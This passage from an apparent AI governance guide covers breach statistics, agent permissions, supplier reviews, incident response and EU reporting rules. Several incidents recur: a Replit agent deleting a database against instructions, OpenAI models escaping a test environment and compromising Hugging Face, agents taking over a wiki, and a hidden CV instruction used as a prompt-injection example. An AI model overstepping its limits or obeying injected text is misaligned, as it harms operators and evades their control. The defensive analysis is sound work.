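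The 2025 percentages correspond to about 78 firms with an AI-related breach, of which 76 lacked AI access controls and 2 had them. Another 522 firms had breaches that did not involve AI, or were unsure whether theirs did. Suppose 90% of those 522 also lacked the controls. Then 14% of firms without controls (76 of 546) had an AI-related breach, compared with 4% of firms with them (2 of 54), and the controls look valuable. If instead 97% of the 522 lacked them, IBM's headline would be the same, but the rates would be 13% and 11%, and the controls would seem to make hardly any difference.

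In the 2026 edition, 40% of all the organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data, which is a near substitute for the missing number. The table also includes two calculations from that edition.

| Edition and assumption | AI-breach rate without controls | AI-breach rate with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, if 90% of the other firms lacked controls | 76 of 546 (14%) | 2 of 54 (4%) |
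| 2025, if 97% of the other firms lacked controls | 76 of 582 (13%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| 2026, if the 40% all had proper controls | 116 of 361 (32%) | 10 of 241 (4%) |
| 2026, if only half of the 40% had proper controls | 116 of 482 (24%) | 10 of 120 (8%) |

The 2026 figures favour access controls, and by a wide margin if the two survey questions are equivalent. They may not be, because one was about "proper" controls and the other about any controls, and a firm could well have controls its own staff would not call proper. If only 8% of all the firms had proper controls, the difference would vanish.

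Other problems bias the results in different directions. A firm that has just had an AI breach has looked harder for missing AI controls than a firm whose breach began with a stolen laptop, which would make controls seem more protective than they are. Firms that hardly use AI make controls seem less protective, because they have few AI controls and little AI for an attacker to breach. The study also includes only firms that were breached, which leaves out those whose controls kept every attacker out, so the rates in the table are not the chance that an ordinary firm will have an AI breach.

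The study is also less independent than it looks, because IBM, which sells identity and encryption products, sponsors, analyses and publishes the Ponemon Institute's research. According to Emerging Europe, the firms reported on themselves and were not randomly sampled, and the researchers believe the sample leans towards firms with more mature privacy and security programmes.

That last point matters to the false-confidence argument because, if the researchers are right about their sample, even a relatively mature group of firms mostly had no access controls on their AI. The accounts and keys that programs use were often unsecured too. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 46% of the organisations secured them in their AI workflows, and that 36% of that group monitored their behaviour, so about one organisation in six did both. A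 firm can therefore have good access tools without applying them to its AI. An assessor should look for the AI systems by name in the access records rather than infer their presence from the overall score.

IBM's data on causes fit the McKinsey case. IBM's press release (2026) lists the most common causes of AI-related breaches as compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), and security teams already know how to deal with both.

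### When better AI raises the security bill

Access also matters because firms tend to give more capable AI more to do. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, builds a mathematical model of what follows. A firm decides how widely to deploy AI, written α, and how much to spend on defending it, written d. Three things are fixed when it decides: the AI's capability, θ; the firm's readiness to make use of AI, μ; and the severity of a breach, λ, which is lower if the firm has separated its systems and restricted access. The firm's profit is:

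(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the productivity gain, and the second is the cost of reorganising work, which grows faster as deployment spreads. The fraction in square brackets is the probability of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with spending on defence. Choi multiplies this probability by λαθ, the damage a breach would do, and finally subtracts the defence spending.

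The argument depends on the θ in the damage term. Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access and more freedom to act, so whoever breaks into one can reach further. This added access and freedom, rather than capability alone, increase the damage.

The firm then chooses the most profitable level of defence. When λθ is greater than 1, it spends α(√(λθ) − 1), and the probability of a breach falls to 1/√(λθ). Defence spending and the remaining expected damage together cost 2√(λθ) − 1 per unit of deployment. The best level of deployment is the productivity gain, θ + μ, minus this cost.

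As an illustration, we compare two firms with readiness set at 4, one where breaches are severe (λ = 4) and one that contains them well (λ = 1).

| Capability (θ) | Productivity gain per unit | Security burden per unit, severe breaches | Best deployment, severe breaches | Best deployment, contained breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 8 |

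When capability rises from 1 to 4 at the firm with severe breaches, the productivity gain rises by 3 and the security burden by 4, so the firm does best to halve its deployment. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. Profit at the best level of deployment is α²/2, so it falls from 2 to 0.5, and the firm would do better to refuse the better model even if it were free. Deployment recovers only once capability exceeds λ. At the firm that contains breaches well, better AI always leads to more deployment.

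Choi assumes that more capable AI systems are given more authority, though he says this does not hold for all of them. He cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access-control frameworks consistently. The survey shows excessive access but, as Choi accepts, does not settle whether more capable agents get more of it. A firm can break the link by upgrading a model without widening its access. The damage term also covers only breaches, so mistakes an agent makes without being attacked would add to the damage.

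The model is most useful to an assessor for separating the likelihood of a breach from its severity, which a single score can blend. Spending on monitoring and incident response, which a firm can increase this year, makes a breach less likely. Severity depends on how the firm has divided up its systems and privileges over many years. A firm with an excellent monitoring team may still have one agent that can reach everything. An assessor could usefully compare that agent's permissions before and after its last model upgrade and ask who approved any increase.

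### Permitted actions in a permissions review

Suppose the invoice assistant has passed every check so far. It has its own identity and a named owner, its keys expire after 15 minutes, and it can read only the accounts mailbox and the ledger. It can draft payments but not release them. In October a supplier sends a reminder for an invoice that the firm paid in March, and the assistant drafts a second payment. The access system confirms the assistant's identity and its permission to draft payments, then lets the draft through, just as it would a correct payment.

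Access control limits what an agent may do, but it cannot detect whether a permitted action is wrong, even when that action departs from the agent's instructions. Finer rules, such as capping payments or restricting them to known suppliers, help up to a point, but a small duplicate invoice from a known supplier would still pass.

Even deciding what to permit an AI agent to do is difficult. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a firm can establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". A firm that grants too little access will find that its agent keeps stopping, but granting broad access means approving actions that nobody has considered.

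Restricting permissions cannot prevent a harmful action that needs the same permission as a useful one. For each thing an agent can change, the assessor can ask whether the firm could remove the harmful use without also stopping the useful one. If the invoice assistant could delete ledger entries, the firm could remove that permission and lose nothing, so the finding would go to the security team. But the assistant needs the same permission to draft any payment, right or wrong, so the assessor should record beside that permission who or what would catch a wrong draft. Here it is the clerk who releases payments, provided the clerk compares each draft with past payments and doesn't simply click "approve".

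## Checking what supplier controls do for AI

A firm that buys an AI assistant can set the assistant's permissions and choose who checks its drafts, but the supplier decides which model the assistant runs on and may hold credentials for the firm's systems. Security teams already have a procedure for checking suppliers, called third-party risk management.

### The five steps of a supplier review

Suppose an insurer wants to buy an assistant that reads claims emails and drafts replies. A small software company makes the assistant, which runs on a large AI company's model.

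The insurer first sorts its suppliers into tiers by how much harm each could do, so that it examines a payroll provider more closely than a caterer. The tier usually depends on what data the supplier handles and how much the firm depends on the service. The claims assistant's supplier is in a high tier because the assistant reads medical details. But the tier doesn't show whether the assistant can only draft replies or also send them, and a low-tier supplier's tier goes out of date if the supplier later adds an AI agent to its product.

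Next, the insurer sends the supplier a questionnaire or downloads documents that the supplier keeps ready. Cisco's *Trust Portal*, for example, offers customers packages that include SOC 2 or ISO 27001 certification, a letter about a penetration test, business continuity and disaster recovery documents, privacy data sheets and a standard risk questionnaire. The answers establish what a supplier will put in writing about its security. None of those documents would tell the insurer how often the assistant misreads a claim. The supplier may have measured that, but the insurer has to ask for the results. (Some questionnaires now include questions about AI, so it is worth checking which edition the supplier filled in.)

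A SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate adds an outside auditor's judgement of how the supplier protects data. Neither requires the auditor to check whether the assistant's drafts are correct, and a SOC 2 report may leave out the large AI company whose model processes every claim. The insurer can identify that company by asking for the supplier's list of subprocessors, the other businesses that handle customers' data on the supplier's behalf. The list normally leaves out open-source software built into the product, because its developers don't receive the data.

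The contract then makes some of these answers binding. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, agrees in its security terms to keep its SOC 2 and ISO certifications and not to materially weaken its security programme when it updates the terms. A supplier could keep both promises and still replace its model with one that is worse at reading claims, because the security programme doesn't cover accuracy. A data processing agreement limits what the supplier may do with personal data, but the insurer should check whether a phrase such as "improving our services" allows the supplier to train models on the insurer's claims.

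The last step is monitoring, which often means repeating the review once a year. Salesloft re-evaluates its own vendors annually, according to its *Security FAQs*. A yearly review will catch a lapsed certificate, but it may come months after a vendor changes its model, and it is far too slow to help during an attack.

### How many firms check their suppliers

Many firms do less than this. The ratings agency Moody's received 1,952 responses to its 2025 survey of nearly 9,000 organisations whose debt it rates. Carrier Management reports that 65% reviewed their software suppliers' security practices every year and 14% had never done so, which suggests that about a fifth did so less often. Yearly reviews were less common among respondents in healthcare, housing and higher education (48%) and among not-for-profit hospitals (43%). Insurers seem to do better. In *Insurers and asset managers strengthen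 cybersecurity oversight and expand budgets*, Mixides (2025) reports that most of the 102 insurers and asset managers in the survey had formal vendor risk programmes.

These figures may make the organisations look better than they are, since they reported on themselves and 78% of those asked did not reply. The survey question was also about suppliers' security, so a firm that reviews every supplier each year may never have asked one about its AI.

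In Moody's previous survey, in 2023, 80% of respondents required a security assessment of new vendors with access to their systems, but only 63% regularly monitored existing vendors, according to Insurance Journal. This gap matters for AI because a supplier can add or replace a model long after the sale. The 63% and the later survey's 65% don't show a trend, because the two surveys asked different questions.

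### The stolen Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to find sales leads. To pass the leads on, it needs access to the company's sales records, which are often in Salesforce. The company therefore gives Drift a token, a string of characters that lets it in without a password. Salesloft, which owned Drift, held these tokens for its customers.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an article on Salesloft's investigation, reports that attackers got into the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers copied large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords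 and keys to other systems. They also stole tokens for other services that customers had connected, including Slack, Google Workspace and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security (2025). On 20 August Salesloft told customers about a security issue and asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but did not mention the stolen tokens. Google issued its public warning six days later.

A supplier review would probably have found nothing wrong. Before the breach, Salesloft said that it held an ISO 27001 certificate and that an outside firm examined both the Salesloft and Drift services every year for a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Sam Curry, CISO of the security company Zscaler, told CyberScoop that "they passed our security questionnaire and probably hundreds, if not thousands of others".

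CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* compares two of the more than 700 customers the attackers targeted. Okta, an identity management company, had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from approved internet addresses, so the token failed when the attackers tried it from another address. At Zscaler the token worked, and the attackers took customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but had left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still used it.

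Restricting the addresses or cancelling the token in July, both ordinary controls, would therefore have protected Zscaler. Both were the customer's responsibility rather than the supplier's. Restricting addresses takes work, and Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) points out that many software suppliers don't offer the option, so an assessor may find it on only a few important connections. But it seems worth the effort. In late October 2025 attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight. Okta was a customer there too, and its *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that Okta again escaped harm.

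The theft supports the claim that AI governance needs good security, because the attack did not rely on a fault in Drift's model and would have worked against any product that held the same tokens. It also gives some reason to doubt maturity scores. Okta and Zscaler are both security companies, and a score for the whole firm would probably not have revealed that one of them had left a disused connection open.

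### The poisoned LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is software that lets a program use more than 100 AI models through one interface. Programmers can install it from PyPI, a public library of Python packages. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions, which stayed available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that these versions searched a computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to an outside address.

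*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to a security tool. LiteLLM scanned its code for vulnerabilities with Trivy, without specifying which version to use. Attackers had published malicious versions of Trivy on 19 March, according to the trade outlet TechInformed. When LiteLLM's build system ran one, it could read the passwords for publishing new releases of LiteLLM, because every step of the build shared one environment and the passwords were stored there permanently. The attackers used those passwords to upload their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. An auditor would normally have counted LiteLLM's code scanning in its favour.

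For LiteLLM's customers, the ordinary control was pinning, which means naming the exact version of a package to install. Customers whose software specified version 1.82.6 never received the poisoned 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, but those whose software was set to install the latest version might have. However, a pinned package also misses security fixes until someone updates it. A middle course is to wait some days before adopting a new release, as LiteLLM now plans to do with the packages it depends on.

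Pinning is harder when a firm doesn't know it uses the package. According to LiteLLM, other software, such as a framework for building AI agents, could have installed the package automatically. The insurer might have run LiteLLM inside its claims assistant without choosing to, and then only the assistant's maker could have pinned it.

LiteLLM also advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. In documentation from early 2025, it had answered the standard audit question by listing an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 1 report, with the Type 2 report still in progress.

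It is less clear who issued LiteLLM's certifications. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain certifications, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work. According to DigitalToday, Delve was already facing allegations that it generated fake data and used auditors whose reviews were a formality. Delve denied the allegations and said that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports. Strike Graph, another compliance company, writes that Delve issued the certifications itself. None of these accounts names an auditor.

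The attack doesn't settle that dispute, since an honest auditor could also have missed the unpinned scanner. According to *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack*, an article by the security vendor Bastion, the SOC 2 criteria require a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its systems, including updates to the packages it depends on. That gives an auditor a reason to check the scanner, but one who tests a sample of changes may never reach it.

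A customer can at least find out who did the audit. A SOC 2 report names the accounting firm that signed it, and an ISO 27001 certificate names the certification body, which the customer can look up in a public register such as IAF CertSearch. After the attack, Dholakia promised in *LiteLLM + Vanta* to renew both the SOC 2 report and the ISO certificate with a different compliance company, Vanta, and independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces the new SOC 2 report but does not mention the ISO certificate, so a customer that relies on the certificate should ask to see it.

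### When a government order removes the model

A supplier's disaster recovery plan usually covers how to restore service after a fire, a hardware failure or an attack. That plan would not have helped Anthropic's customers on 12 June 2026, when the company's systems were working but the law required it to cut off access.

That evening Anthropic received a US export control order barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that might let attackers use the model to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied in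 its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too.

Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable was available again worldwide by 1 July. Customers without special permission had been cut off for almost three weeks.

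A firm that depended on Fable first needed to know where it was using the model. Another law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to search for every direct and indirect connection, looking for model names and aliases, such as a setting that always selects the newest model. The insurer might have found nothing in its own code because the connection was inside the claims assistant, so it would have needed an answer from the assistant's maker.

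The insurer also needed a substitute it had already tested. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so changing the setting might have taken minutes. But Greenberg Traurig warns companies to check first whether their own policies, promises to customers, validation procedures or industry rules require a review. If the insurer had kept 200 past claims and the correct replies, it could have run the claims through Opus 4.8 that night and compared the results. Without them, it would have had to switch without testing or have staff write the replies by hand, if it still employed enough people who knew how.

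Data terms can also differ between models from the same supplier. Anthropic required customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A firm that had promised its clients that no AI supplier would keep their data could have broken that promise by upgrading to Fable.

A competitor's newest model would have been an unreliable backup. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another AI developer limited its latest models to a small group of partners at the government's request. A safer backup is a model the firm already uses and has tested, preferably from a second company in case all of the first company's models become unavailable.

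Something similar could happen again. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that the June order had not needed review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a framework for advanced models that the administration reportedly completed in August but did not publish. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. A customer therefore can't read the rules that might delay or remove the model it relies on.

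### Questions to add to a supplier review

1. Which of our systems can your product enter, and can we restrict the addresses from which its tokens work? Okta's restriction stopped the attackers who got into Zscaler's data.
2. If we stop using the product, who cancels its access, and on what day? Zscaler's token outlived its use of Drift.
3. Which actions can the product take without our approval, and does anything besides the model's instructions prevent the others? A supplier's tier doesn't show this.
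4. Which model does the product use, and how much notice will you give before changing it? Security terms like Salesloft's do not cover a change that only makes the answers worse.
5. How often does the product make mistakes on work like ours, and can we repeat the test after each change? A SOC 2 report does not have to cover this.
6. Do you or your model supplier keep our data or train on it, and would a new model change the answer? Fable came with a new retention rule.
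7. Which outside packages does the product include, and how soon do you install new versions? A customer could have received the poisoned LiteLLM without choosing it.
8. Who signed your SOC 2 report, and which body issued your ISO certificate? LiteLLM's customers had reason to ask.
9. What would we use tomorrow if your model became unavailable tonight, and when did you last test it? Fable's users had no warning.

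## Checking whether incident response works for AI failures

Even a firm with careful suppliers will have failures, so the assessor also needs to check how the firm responds to them. Security teams commonly divide incident response into six stages: prepare, detect, contain, remove the cause, recover and learn. A good test is to work through two incidents using the firm's existing plan.

In the first case, a thief logs in to a retailer's customer service system with an employee's stolen password and copies customer records. In the second, the retailer uses an AI agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and the refund policy, and pays refunds of up to £200 without human approval. After the supplier updates the underlying model, the agent misapplies the rule on sale items for three weeks. It gets about one decision in 25 wrong, paying some customers who don't qualify and refusing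 others who do.

### Preparing for a failure and noticing it

Most of the preparation for the theft also helps with the refunds. The retailer has staff on call at night, someone with authority to shut systems down, a routine for preserving evidence, and a list of the customers, insurers and regulators it may have to notify. A firm without these would struggle with either incident, which supports the foundation argument. But an on-call engineer can't tell whether a refund is correct, so the plan also needs someone who knows the refund policy, a contact at the AI supplier, and enough trained staff to handle refunds by hand.

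The two incidents differ most in how the firm finds out. Security software looks for signs the thief may leave, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or thousands of records copied at midnight. The refund agent uses its own account, works from its usual server and stays under its £200 limit. Customers who receive too much rarely complain, and those who receive nothing complain to customer service rather than to the security team. Even Anthropic, an AI company, took two months to detect and report a false tip that its model had sent to a police website.

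The retailer is more likely to notice the problem in its business figures, such as total refunds on sale items or the number of refusals that staff overturn. It can also have someone check a random sample of decisions. If 4% of decisions are wrong and a reviewer checks 20 a day, the chance of finding at least one error is 56% in one day (1 − 0.96²⁰) and 91% over three days. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error and that the agent normally makes almost none. An assessor should also ask whether the reviewer can open an incident, because in some firms only the security team can.

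### Who can stop the agent

To contain the theft, the security team disables the stolen account and ends its open sessions. It can do the same to the refund agent if the agent has its own account, but deciding who has the authority to do so is harder. A CISO who would immediately lock out an intruder may not feel entitled to close the refund desk on a busy Saturday because some answers look wrong. The plan should therefore name someone in the business, such as the head of customer service, who can stop the agent on suspicion alone. It should also name a deputy and let the on-call engineer act if neither answers.

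The retailer could keep the agent running but remove its permission to pay, so that it only drafts refunds for staff to approve. Whether the retailer restricts the agent or switches it off, the control has to work from outside the model, because an instruction to stop is only more input to the model. The Replit agent, for example, deleted a database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Someone must then check the payment records, because refunds may still be waiting in a queue or a second copy of the agent may be running. An assessor can ask the firm to stop one agent during a quiet hour and measure the time until its last action goes through.

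### What to log

A security plan usually covers servers, accounts and files. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI in critical infrastructure, argues that an AI incident plan must also cover seven other objects. The review drew this list from published research and did not test it in real incidents, but the list works well as a checklist. The table applies it to the refund agent.

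| Object | What to record for each decision | What responders may need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its name, version and settings | Return to an earlier version |
| Data | The order details the agent saw | Correct a wrong order record |
| Prompts | The standing instructions and the customer's message | Restore the last approved instructions |
| Outputs | The reply and the amount paid or refused | Find and correct wrong decisions |
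| Retrieval sources | The edition of the refund policy the agent looked up | Withdraw an outdated policy |
| Tool permissions | What the agent could do, and what it did | Remove its permission to pay |
| Decision authority | Whether the agent decided alone, or who approved | Give the decisions back to staff |

If the retailer deletes these records after 14 days, it can't reconstruct the first week of a three-week failure. A sensible retention period is longer than any failure is likely to go unnoticed, though the records need protection because they contain customers' messages. Asking the agent why it paid a refund is no substitute for the records, because it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

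### Removing the cause and reversing the decisions

After the theft, the security team resets the password, closes off the way the thief got it, and looks for anything the thief left behind. With the refund agent, the team may not be able to reproduce the fault. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so an engineer who retries a bad case may see the correct refund and conclude that the problem is gone.

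The engineer has to repeat the test many times. If a message produces a wrong answer on 4% of attempts, the engineer needs 74 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. After a fix, the engineer can run another 74 attempts. If the error rate were still 4%, there would be only a 5% chance that all 74 answers would be correct.

The retailer can't repair the model, because it belongs to the supplier. The retailer can report the fault and wait, go back to an earlier version if the supplier still offers one, or rewrite the agent's instructions and test again. For a rule as simple as the one on sale items, the most dependable fix is to have ordinary software, instead of the model, check the order and make the decision before any payment.

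Restoring systems from a clean backup, which is often how firms recover from an intrusion, would not help here because a backup from three weeks ago would also erase thousands of correct refunds. Staff must instead find every decision the agent has made since the fault began and check each one against the policy. The retailer then pays the customers it wrongly refused and decides whether to ask for money back from those it wrongly paid. It also has to correct anything that relied on the wrong decisions, such as a fraud flag on a customer whose claim was valid.

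In the last stage, the retailer can add the bad cases to the tests it runs before each model change, and check whether any of its other agents use the same model. It should also record near misses, such as a wrong refund that a clerk caught in time. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models refers to near misses, although the EU's AI Act does not.

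### How harm grows with detection time

A rough estimate shows where faster response would help most. Suppose the refund agent makes 500 decisions a day and gets 4% of them wrong, each error costs the firm or a customer £60, and checking one past decision costs £2. All these figures are invented. The harm is then:

days until the agent stops × 500 × (0.04 × £60 + £2)

This comes to £2,200 a day. The £2 applies to every decision, right or wrong, because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong.

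| Days until the agent stops | Wrong decisions | Harm from errors | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | £1,200 | £1,000 | £2,200 |
| 7 | 140 | £8,400 | £7,000 | £15,400 |
| 21 | 420 | £25,200 | £21,000 | £46,200 |
| 60 | 1,200 | £72,000 | £60,000 | £132,000 |

Each hour's delay in stopping the agent costs about £92, so a fast off switch saves little if the failure has already run for three weeks. Checking 20 decisions a day would cost £40 a day and find the first error in just under two days on average, which would cut the cost of the failure from £46,200 to about £4,000. On these figures, daily checks pay for themselves if such a failure happens about once every three years.

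Real harm may grow faster than the estimate if customers tell each other about the generous refunds. The estimate also doesn't suit an agent that can do all its damage at once. If an agent deletes a database in seconds, neither early detection nor a quick halt will save the data, so the firm needs tighter permissions beforehand and good backups to restore from.

Firms should also be careful about when they start measuring response time. Thapa and colleagues measure from the start of the unsafe behaviour until someone confirms that it is contained. If the retailer measures from the first alert instead, it could report a response time of one hour for a failure that lasted three weeks.

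### What surveys show about firms' readiness

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security, privacy and governance workers, surveyed more than 3,400 of them worldwide for its 2026 AI poll. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 38% worked for organisations with a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. Another 30% said their organisation had a limited policy, and 25% said it had none. In the same poll, 38% were confident in their board's understanding of AI risks and its action to address them.

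In an earlier release from the same poll, ISACA (2026) reports that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed it would take no more than an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 12% reported having a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. At least 20% of respondents therefore believed their organisation could halt a system within an hour even though it had no such process.

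The 56% is the share of people who didn't know the answer, not the share of firms that are slow. A privacy officer may not know how quickly the firm could stop an AI system, even if the on-call engineer does. ISACA overlooks this in its release on the 681 European respondents it surveyed from 6 to 22 February 2026. Because 59% of them did not know and only 21% said half an hour or less, ISACA suggests that most organisations' AI systems could run unchecked for more than half an hour. But some of the 59% may work for firms that could stop a system in minutes. On the other hand, the question was about security incidents, and a firm that can quickly halt a hacked agent may take much longer to decide to halt one that is issuing wrong refunds. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI audit and security, and its announcements give no response rate.

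A second survey, published in the security company Check Point's 2026 cloud security report, is relevant to logging. Check Point sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in results that worry firms. The survey covered 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals in early 2026. TechInformed reports that 54% had confirmed at least one AI-related security incident, and another 24% suspected one but lacked the records to confirm it. About three in ten of those who had confirmed or suspected an incident therefore could not establish whether it had happened.

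The incidents in that survey included staff using unapproved AI, attackers using AI to write phishing messages, and data leaking to AI services. Wrong decisions by a firm's own AI agent don't fit any of these categories. Firms may well have even worse records of such decisions, since security logs normally show that an agent made a payment but not why.

### Which failures a firm must report

The stolen password and the wrong refunds also differ in whom the law requires the retailer to tell. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a personal data breach triggers the duty to notify. This is a breach of security that leads to personal data being lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. It doesn't require an attacker, so the refund agent would cause one if it emailed a customer's address to a stranger, but not merely by paying the wrong amount.

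Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, must report serious incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk uses, which include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, but not refunds.

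| Event | Personal data breach? | Serious incident under Article 73? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the customer records | Yes | No, because no AI system caused it |
| The refund agent pays wrong amounts | No | Probably not, because refunds are not a listed high-risk use |
| The refund agent emails a customer's details to a stranger | Yes | Probably not, for the same reason |
| A hiring tool marks down older applicants | No | Possibly, if it breaches equality law |

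The provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after learning of it, but 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. An engineer may want to start by rewriting the instructions to see whether the fault disappears, so the plan should require saving a copy of the original system before anyone changes it.

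Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the reporting duty in Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026. However, the EU amended the Act in July, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reporting duty will therefore probably have no practical effect until then, though many guides still give 2 August 2026 as its start date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Commission had still not published its final guidance on Article 73 in July.

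Even then, the Act will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private firm's current hiring tool could therefore stay outside the reporting duty for years. The firm's lawyers would have to judge whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

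Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this duty covered an incident in July but may not cover future ones. In the July incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, which Hennis thinks did not obviously meet the legal definition. These reports go to the regulator, not to the model's customers, so a retailer that wants its supplier to tell it about such incidents should ask for that in the contract.

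## Attacks that work by persuading the model

The refund agent made its mistakes without anyone trying to mislead it, but some customers may also send it messages meant to get refunds the policy doesn't allow. "Adversarial behaviour" can mean either people attacking a model, as these customers would be, or a model acting against its operator's wishes. Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in text it reads, is an attack by people.

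### Why SQL injection has a cure

SQL injection, the weakness CodeWall reported in McKinsey's Lilli platform, is a similar-looking attack that security teams have dealt with for almost thirty years. A shop's website would have the same weakness if staff searched for orders by surname and the program built its database command by pasting in whatever they typed.

A parameterised query prevents this attack. The program sends the database the command with a gap where the surname belongs, and supplies the surname separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats anything in the gap as a name to look up. If an attacker types a command there, the database searches for it as a surname and finds no match.

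This defence doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Programmers have to use it everywhere, but once they have corrected a place they missed, as McKinsey did, they can consider the fault closed.

### Why a language model has no such boundary

Many experienced security professionals assume that prompt injection works like SQL injection, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He considers the comparison dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, NCSC blog, 8 December 2025).

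His example is a recruitment system that uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence as one continuous text.

A model breaks this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token should come next. This process has no equivalent of the gap in a database command. Developers can make the attack less likely to work by marking where the CV begins and ends, or by training the model to give priority to the developers' instructions. But the model still responds to the marks by predicting tokens, and a cleverly worded CV may change those predictions.

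David C therefore suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with little authority can trick into using its greater authority for them. For example, a clerk who isn't allowed to open the payroll file might get the backup program to copy it into the clerk's folder. An engineer can fix the backup program by making it check the clerk's permissions before copying anything. Such a check is unreliable in a language model, because the model can't reliably tell which words came from the recruiter and which from the candidate.

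The argument applies to current language models, and David C hedges it, writing that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection the way SQL injection was fixed. Someone may design a model that keeps instructions and data apart, and better training could make successful attacks much rarer. But a low failure rate is less reassuring against attackers than against accidents, because attackers can keep trying until they find a wording that works.

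### A vulnerability that stays open

Security programmes often measure how many known vulnerabilities they have fixed and how quickly. This measure suits prompt injection poorly. If the recruitment team installs a filter and marks the problem "fixed", the firm's figures improve even though a hidden sentence may still work.

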